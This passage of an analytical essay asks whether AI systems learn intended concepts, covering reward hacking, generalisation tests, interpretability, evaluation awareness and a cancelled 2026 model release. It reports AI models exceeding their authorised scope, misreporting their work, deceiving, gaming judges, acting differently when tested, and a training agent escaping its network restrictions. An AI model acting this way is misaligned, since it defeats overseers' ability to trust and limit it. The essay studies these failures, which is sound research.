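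They also tried to stop the search before it did harm, without knowing which answers were right. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores so far, assumes the curve with the higher mean represents the right answers, and estimates n*. With the 8-billion-parameter scorer, it raised final accuracy on the harmed problems from 4.9% to 8.6% and used 28% fewer answers across all problems. So a breaking point can sometimes be estimated in advance, contrary to Maier and colleagues' general claim, but using the estimate recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The method also needs enough wrong answers to estimate their spread, and a few thousand scores would probably not reveal a high-scoring wrong answer that occurs once in a million.

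Other ways of optimising a score produce the same failures. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, finds them in reinforcement learning and direct training on preferences as well as in best-of-N selection. In Kenton and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, for example, the producer learned to impersonate its judge. Searching over prompts can also cause these failures. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case where one change to a prompt raised a measure of how well a model's explanations matched the desired ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change worked by copying the desired wording, and the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

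### Larger models and better scorers

Training the scorer on more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues proved a limit for a simple model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the scorer learns from M comparisons, and K is the amount of optimisation, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a new request. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't help the system do better than picking the best of those. If p is 1, the limit from the data is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 37%. The same formula suggests that a system should increase its search at most roughly in proportion to its comparisons, since searching further brings no extra benefit and risks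 exploiting the scorer's errors.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest scorer, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best true gain, compared with 99.0% for one based on ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is much better evidence that the gains grow slowly than that they follow √(ln M) exactly.

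Larger scorers also help. With 8,192 answers, accuracy on all problems in Yano and colleagues' experiment was 37.3% with a scorer of 1.7 billion parameters, 37.5% with 4 billion and 39.5% with 8 billion. But a scorer that does better on a fixed test isn't always better to optimise against. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories that a judge would prefer. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced better peak results in seven of eight matched comparisons.

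In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the story-writer's rating rose to 803 points and then fell to 501. A judge of the same size with no special training produced a writer rated 542 at the same stage. Larger judges that gave only a verdict did produce better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer.

These ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. It also gave only verdicts. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the difference. Still, the reversal shows why accuracy on ordinary stories is a poor basis for choosing a judge. As the writer learns, it produces stories unlike those in the test, and the judge's errors on the new stories determine what it learns next.

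Using several scorers makes it harder to find an object that scores highly without fitting the intended concept, because more of them have to rate it highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more pessimistic way of choosing answers, cites evidence that such ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it. Amodei and colleagues had warned that some bad behaviour could affect all the rewards at once. If ten scorers learn to rate burritos from the same unpoisoned examples, a search may still find a poisoned burrito that all ten rate highly.

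## Whether generalisation can be checked before use

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a system could learn from people's judgements of its plans. They came closest to agreeing on how to settle the dispute. Christiano wrote that each thought the other was wrong about an empirical question, but that perhaps they could agree that the question was empirical. He also had practical reasons to start with learning. People in the future will have more powerful learners, so he wanted researchers to look for problems that learning can't solve and postpone the rest. He thought building abilities in by hand had a poor record, even for something as basic as reasoning with probabilities.

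Yudkowsky's main worry was whether any experiment could settle his disagreement with Christiano "before the mission-critical stage". He imagined two experiments that would not, and how the two of them would argue over the results. In the first, simple learning systems get the concept wrong. Christiano says that more predictive power will fix this, and Yudkowsky answers that the world may end before anyone has that much. In the second, small models learn the concept perfectly, but Yudkowsky objects that the test problems were just like the training problems. Christiano replies that this is a good model of a superhuman system, because such a system would also generalise better across larger differences. Yudkowsky thinks this reply assumes what the experiment was supposed to test.

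The impostor calculation shows how a test could miss a fault in this way. A system that considers 100 candidates for each burrito has a 90% chance of making 1,000 real burritos in a row, but one that considers ten million will make an impostor almost every time. A test with ten million candidates would reveal the fault, but if an impostor could do enough harm, that test would itself belong to the stage Yudkowsky was worried about.

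He suspected they also disagreed about how well people need to understand a system before relying on it, but he didn't object to trying both approaches in parallel.

### Passing one unfamiliar test and failing the next

Designers can't test a system on every kind of new case, so they would like success on one kind to predict success on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it does, using a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "a man is asleep on a bench" implies "a man is resting", but not "a man is waiting for a train".

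They fine-tuned seven language models on small samples from one of two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI or MNLI, then tested each model on that collection and on seven others. These are the results for the largest model from each of two families, after training on 128 pairs from SNLI. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and guessing would score 50%.

| Test collection | OPT (30 billion parameters) | OLMo2 (32 billion parameters) |
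|---|---|---|
| SNLI (the training collection) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT did no better than guessing on PAWS, but a designer who tested it only on MNLI might conclude that it had learned what "implies" means. How hard a test was also depended on the model. OPT scored 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS.

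These scores can still make generalisation look more consistent than it is. A model that improves on familiar pairs usually improves on unfamiliar ones too, so its scores on any two tests tend to rise together during training. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model at many points in its training. For each test, they fitted a curve that predicts the model's score from its accuracy on familiar pairs at the same point, and then calculated

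residual = actual score − predicted score

Suppose a model with 90% accuracy on familiar pairs usually scores 60% on HANS, a test built to expose reliance on superficial clues. If it scores 65% at one point in training, the residual is +5. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their residuals. It is positive if the model tends to do unexpectedly well on both tests at the same points.

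The researchers found no general pattern. The partial correlation between the same two tests could be positive for one model and negative for another, and the correlations didn't become stronger in larger models. So if a burrito classifier does better than expected on burritos in blue foil, that may not help predict how it will do on burritos from another kitchen, let alone poisoned ones.

The method deliberately removes the benefit of being a better model overall, which optimists care about. Among the OPT models trained on SNLI, the one with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on MNLI and 58.8% on HANS, compared with 78.6% and 51.4% for the one with 2.7 billion. General improvement therefore carried over to some unfamiliar tests, but not to PAWS, where both models were at chance.

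Both model families are old and weak by 2026 standards, and the study covers only one task, partly because few other tasks have enough purpose-built test sets. The researchers also couldn't determine whether the models had seen some of the test pairs in pretraining. The exact scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the study does show that passing one shifted test doesn't establish that a model has learned the intended rule.

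### Searching for trouble before it happens

If designers can collect some of the new cases in advance, they can check whether the training data contain enough information about those cases, as the methods for testable learning do. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned Rejectron into the Detectron, a practical check of this kind for a classifier that is already in use.

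1. The designers train rival classifiers that agree with the original on its training data but disagree with it on as many of the unlabelled new cases as possible.
2. They train another set of rivals in the same way, using held-out cases from the old source in place of the new cases.
3. If the rivals manage to disagree with the original much more often on the new cases than on the old ones, the designers conclude that the original may not be reliable on the new cases.

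Rejectron copies every training example many times so that, when the rivals are trained, agreement on the training data counts for more than disagreement on the new cases. This is impractical for a large data set. The Detectron instead gives each disagreement a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new cases. With 50 new cases, the disagreements have a total weight of at most 50/51, slightly less than that of one training example.

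Not every change triggers a warning, because the rivals are the same kind of model as the original and learn in the same way. If the classifier's design makes it ignore where a burrito lies in the picture, its rivals will too. But if the new burritos contain toxin and the classifier has a toxin input, a rival can easily reject them while agreeing with the classifier about all the toxin-free examples. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron detects harmful changes better than earlier methods, particularly when new cases are few, and that it can work with as few as ten.

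The designers can't tell from a warning which classifier is right. Like the earlier methods, the Detectron also can't detect a toxin that none of the inputs measure, and it needs a sample of the new cases, which nobody has until the system starts searching for new kinds of burrito.

An adversary can do some of that searching during testing. OpenAI uses AI attackers to look for prompts that make its models misbehave, and trains the models to resist them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in each of its fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which tests whether the resistance carries over to an unfamiliar attacker. Other tests allow an attacker several attempts and count the model as successful only if it resists all of them. This is a much better guide to how the model will behave when someone is searching for failures than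 an average over single attempts.

Even a very high average can be misleading. OpenAI reports that resistance to one set of attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. But if each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The test also can't reveal failures that the attacker can't produce, as with the mazes that an adversary chose for the cheese-seeking agents.

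### Predicting the rule from inside a network

The theorem about feedback on honesty doesn't cover methods that use a model's internal workings. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked inside small networks for evidence that would predict which of several rules that fit the training data each network would apply to new cases.

One study trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets. The networks could learn either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up in the right order, so "(())" is acceptable but "))((" is not. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so both rules fit the labels. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

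The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Sixty-six networks accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, in line with the nesting rule. Many of the others came closer to one rule than the other but followed neither strictly. In some cases, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training examples changed the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

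Another 18 networks followed a rule that the researchers had not planned for, accepting an unfamiliar string only if it began with an opening bracket. This rule doesn't fit the training data, because half of the unacceptable training strings also begin with an opening bracket, but the networks still handled familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. The two behaviours together form a rule that fits the examples, but someone listing plausible rules would be unlikely to include it.

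The researchers tried to predict each network's behaviour from its attention heads, which control how much a Transformer draws on each part of its input. In some networks, a head consistently separated positions where more brackets had closed than opened from other positions. Following the nesting rule requires this information, but counting alone does not. The researchers identified these heads using only familiar strings.

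One-layer networks never had these heads and never learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, but only 68% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had such a head. A designer could therefore be fairly confident about a network's rule after finding such a head, but would still be unsure after finding none.

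Li and colleagues also compared this sign with simpler information. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random nesting network above a random network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. "Training settings" here means the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of a training penalty on large weights.

| Information used | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with an unfamiliar combination of settings |
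|---|---|---|
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of the special head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For networks similar to those already studied, the way researchers had trained them predicted generalisation better than internal signs did. That advantage almost disappeared when the combination of training settings was new, while the internal signs remained moderately informative, with a score of 0.73. The internal signs therefore have some value in the situation where designers most need help, though they are far from a guarantee.

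The general statistics did about as well as the special head, and calculating them required no knowledge of the nesting rule. But to learn how to interpret them, the researchers needed other networks whose behaviour on the unfamiliar strings they had already recorded. For the burrito problem, this would require a collection of similar classifiers already tested on poisoned burritos. Predicting maze agents' choices from their training history also relied on tests of similar agents.

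A component can help predict which rule a network will follow without carrying out that rule. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. This weakened nesting behaviour in networks with one type of special head, as expected, but strengthened it in networks with another type, so those heads had been weakening the behaviour that their presence helped to predict. On familiar strings, the change lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated. An engineer who disables a component and finds no effect on ordinary tests therefore can't conclude that it will be unimportant on other inputs.

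A second experiment, on turning English statements into questions, gave a similar but weaker result. Across 79 small language models, 76% of those with a corresponding head mostly followed the grammatical rule the head suggested. Both tasks were artificial, with rules the researchers knew in advance. The bracket networks had at most 153,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues expect the method to be harder to use on large models, where single heads matter less. The method is promising for checking a concept before use, but so far the evidence comes only from very simple concepts.

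### When a system recognises the test

A capable system may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This creates a version of the unseen-dimension problem, because every test case is part of a test, just as every training burrito was free of toxin. Adding more test cases therefore can't show how the system behaves outside tests, unless the system fails to notice that it is being tested.

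Recent models often seem to notice when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. Forkast reports that Apollo found it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, when the model reasoned at length. These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't establish a trend. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

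A system that behaves better when it recognises a test may fail more often elsewhere than its test results suggest. Suppose a system exceeds its authority in 1% of tests, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 41% of the tests, all its failures come from the other 59%, so it fails in 1%/0.59, or about 1.7%, of those. If it recognises 95%, it fails in 20% of the rest. A system that recognised every test would pass them all, and the designers would learn nothing about what it does elsewhere. These examples are pessimistic, since a system may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

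It is also hard to measure how often a system recognises a test. OpenAI looks for a related behaviour by checking whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers includes discussion of how the model will be graded or monitored. But a model can consider grading or monitoring without writing about it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The true rate of recognition may therefore be higher than the written reasoning suggests.

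A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use if it recognises that its actions have no real consequences. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Eastern Eye reports in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* that the model completed an unauthorised attack through another organisation's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

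OpenAI's own tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Both rankings could be correct, because the tasks and safeguards differed, and because a model with better hacking skills will complete more of the attacks it attempts. But anyone who had seen only one of these tests would have wrongly predicted the result of the other, as with OPT on MNLI and PAWS.

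### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Testing can still catch serious problems in capable systems. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately report what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

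The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes Jain's difficulty in balancing this ability with staying within limits. Users want a system to keep going when it meets an obstacle, unless the obstacle is a limit that someone has set. A website might refuse a connection because of a temporary fault or a deliberate restriction. Training that rewards a system for getting past faults may also teach it to get past restrictions, unless the examples distinguish between them. This is one possible explanation for the failures, whose causes OpenAI planned to investigate.

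The case is evidence against the most pessimistic version of Yudkowsky's worry, because a highly capable model showed its fault before release. But designers learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. After GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI added a statement to the model's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Nobody outside the company can tell how many other faults GPT-6.1 had, or how many similar faults testing has missed in models that OpenAI did release.

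Checking a system before use also depends on containing it during training, because some failures happen before the final tests. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training found a way around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that this was a different model from GPT-6.1. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

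OpenAI later cut off its most capable models' internet access, resumed training them, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Thezvi argues that similar scores are a bad sign because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

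None of this establishes whether GPT-6.1 had learned the intended concept of an authorised action. A system can exceed its authority because it misclassifies an action as authorised, or because it classifies the action correctly and takes it anyway. In the UK institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it. One justification in its reasoning was that the action was harmless, which suggests that it had classified the action correctly and had a different aim. Another was that nothing explicitly forbade the action, which could reflect a narrower concept of what a limit covers. GPT-6.1's failures could have had either cause, and a test that only counts violations can't distinguish between them.
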